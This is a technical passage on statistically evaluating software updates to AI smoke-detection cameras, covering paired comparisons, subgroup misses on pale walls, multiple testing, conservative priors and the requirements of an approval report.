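In a paired comparison, the evaluator runs both versions on the same clips and records which versions detect the smoke in each clip. Here both versions detect it in 9,860 clips and both miss it in 60. Only the old version detects it in 40 clips, and only the new version does in another 40. Only those last 80 clips help determine which version is better.

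If the update made no difference on average, each of the 80 clips would be equally likely to favour either version. McNemar's test for paired results compares the actual split with that even one. The split was 40 to 40, so this test also gives no evidence of a change in the overall miss rate. Pairing does make the estimate more precise, because the 95 percent interval for the change in the miss rate is about 0.18 percentage points either way, compared with 0.28 if the agency had tested each version on a different set of 10,000 clips.

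The result changes when the agency applies the test to the pale-wall clips alone. The versions disagree on 40 of them, and the old version is right every time. If the two versions were equally accurate on these clips, this would happen by chance about once in a trillion tests.

But someone has to think of that group first. The agency can list groups in advance from the conditions of use, such as smoke colour, wall colour, light level and distance. It should include combinations, because pale smoke and pale walls may be a problem only together, and a table that listed them separately would mix the 40 new misses with many clips that cause no trouble.

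If the agency tests 50 groups with a 5 percent error rate for each, and the results are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one group will look worse purely by chance. The agency can divide the 5 percent among the groups and require 0.1 percent for each. The pale-wall result would still be clear at that stricter threshold.

Small groups have the opposite problem, because a model that detects smoke in all 20 clips of a group could still have a true miss rate of nearly 14 percent for that group. The agency should record such a group as untested or collect more clips of it.

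The agency should also have someone watch the new misses. Watching forty clips takes perhaps an hour, and a person would soon notice that all the walls were white. This can reveal a group that nobody had listed. Because the person finds the pattern after seeing the results, the agency should confirm it on fresh clips.

The comparison should also include the time to alarm, because a version that detects the same smoke 40 seconds later has the same number of misses.

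### How much of the old evidence survives

Much of the evidence about the hardware still applies after the model is retrained, because retraining does not change how the housing withstands humidity or how the mounting withstands vibration. The factory inspections also remain relevant. But the tests for smoke detection, false alarms and the edges of the camera's view depend on the model, so they need to be repeated unless there is reason to think the earlier results still apply.

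The agency doesn't need such a reason for the clips, because it can cheaply run all 10,000 again. The evidence worth carrying over is the results of the 60 fires and any record of months in real buildings, because both are expensive to reproduce.

Suppose the evaluator is 95 percent sure of claim A, that the old version loses to the spot detectors in fewer than 5 percent of fires. The evaluator also has a confidence of 1 − d in claim B, that the update made nothing worse. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most 0.05 + d, so

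P(A and B) ≥ 0.95 − d

If both claims are true, the new version also loses in fewer than 5 percent of fires. With d = 0.05, the evaluator can be at least 90 percent confident of that without another test fire, even if the two claims are not independent.

Strictly, the 95 percent from a test describes how often the method errs, but this sum requires the evaluator's probability that the claim is true. The two figures are nearly equal for 60 fires without a loss if the evaluator had no strong opinion beforehand.

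The guaranteed confidence shrinks with each update. If d is 0.02 every time, it falls to 0.71 after 12 updates. The bound on the camera's performance also never improves, because each new version keeps the old limit even if it performs much better than the last.

Everything then depends on d, and the clips are the main evidence for it. In this example they show that claim B is false for pale smoke on pale walls, so the 60 fires no longer support using the camera in the library. The agency has to burn at least those fires again. The clips are reassuring for other rooms, because the new version made no new mistakes on 9,800 of them. With 95 percent confidence, it would make new mistakes on fewer than about 0.03 percent of similar clips. But someone drew the line between the two groups after seeing the results, which is another reason to repeat the comparison on fresh clips.

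Bayesian methods for assessing software reliability start from a belief about a failure rate, called a prior, and update it with test results. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One*, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) showed that an evaluator who reuses the belief about the old version as the prior for the new one, assuming this is cautious if the new version is at least as good, can be too optimistic even when certain that the new software is better. They propose a conservative method that combines evidence about the old system with the assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement.

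For example, suppose the limit on the miss rate is 1 percent, and the evaluator thinks the old version's rate is equally likely to be 0.5, 1.5 or 3 percent. The new version detects smoke in all 150 clips of a test. An evaluator who started from the belief about the old version would be 81 percent confident that the new version meets the limit.

But suppose the update would have cut a miss rate of 3 percent to 1.5 percent and left the other two rates unchanged, so that the new version is never worse than the old one. A camera that misses 3 percent has only a 1 percent chance of getting through 150 clips without a miss, while one that misses 1.5 percent has a 10 percent chance. The update has made the fault smaller but harder for the test to catch. Starting from the correct belief, the evaluator should be only 69 percent confident.

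### Twelve releases in a year

Suppose the company releases a version every month, and each one is very slightly worse than the limit allows. The agency uses a test that wrongly passes such a version 5 percent of the time. If the 12 tests are independent, the calculation used earlier for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one version passes:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

The agency could keep the chance of any error over the whole year below 5 percent by allowing each test an error rate of about 0.4 percent. A test that required detection in every clip would then need about 1.8 times as many clips.

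That calculation assumes the agency tests each version on a fresh set of clips. If it reuses one set that happens to contain few difficult clips, every version will score better than it should, and a whole year of unacceptable versions could pass. Repeating the test with the same clips therefore adds little protection.

Reusing a test does more harm if the developers learn from the results, as with Fibresolve's test patients, and even the total score gives them some information. If they made 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 1 percent and with unrelated errors, the best version would have about 81 misses on average, instead of 100, by chance alone. Choosing it would look like progress even though it is no better than the others. Once the developers have used a test to choose what to submit, the 5 percent error rate no longer applies to that test.

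The old clips are still useful for finding regressions, because the paired comparison requires cases that the previous version has already processed. But both versions can also be run on new clips, and approval should depend on those results.

### What the evaluation report would have to require

The report for the library's camera should identify the exact version by the release level that the camera displays and by a hash like the one proposed for the press camera. A model name is too vague, because Bosch wrote its 2024 planning manual for firmware 8.81 but offers version 9.40 for the same camera on its product page.

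The report should also list the permitted changes. Staff could adjust site settings within the range the agency tested. A retrained model would need a new comparison with both the approved original and the latest version, as in the American plans for medical devices. The criteria for that comparison would limit new misses in each listed group as well as in total. Before installing the new version in a building where the results had become worse, the company would have to notify the official responsible for that building.

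Where the cybersecurity chapter of the 2025 edition applies, NFPA requires owners to have necessary security updates installed at least once a year, so the owner can't refuse all updates. It exempts some updates to gateways and firewalls from the usual retest if they don't affect the system's site-specific or executive software. The company should therefore supply security fixes and new models as separate files. If it combined them, the library would have to either leave a known security flaw unfixed or install a model that nobody had tested on white walls.

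The agency should test every new model on clips that its developers have never seen, with enough in each group to reveal a serious increase in misses. Some clips should come from buildings where the camera already operates. The agency should keep the test clips secret until it retires them from the approval test, then release them for training.

Monitoring is difficult because a library may go for decades without a fire, so a clean record gives almost no evidence of how often the camera misses smoke. Cameras readily raise false alarms, and a company that responded only to complaints about them could make its model less and less sensitive. Technicians should therefore release harmless test smoke in the room itself after each update and at fixed intervals. If the camera misses pale smoke 21 percent of the time, ten independent trials have about a 90 percent chance of producing at least one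 miss. Trials in one room are never fully independent, so technicians should vary the position of the smoke and the time of day.

The owner also has to report changes to the room. FM Approvals requires a trouble signal when the image loses contrast or clarity, but a freshly painted white wall gives a clear picture and so wouldn't trigger it. If a different library with dark walls had installed the new version safely, painting the walls white could raise the camera's miss rate without a software change. A charter like Naser's could list repainting, new lamps, exhibitions and tall shelves as special conditions that require a call to the engineer.

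Finally, the report should expire. An approval that VdS (2026) issued for a conventional multi-sensor detector lasts four years. A revised standard can also end an approval, and Intertek (2025) will withdraw reports on smoke detectors that have not been updated to a new revision by 30 September 2028. The camera's report could last a year at first, with renewal dependent on tests with recent clips. Expiry should stop the company from selling more cameras or installing new models, but it shouldn't switch off a camera that people rely on. The library should have a fixed time to obtain a renewed report or put spot detectors back on the ceiling.
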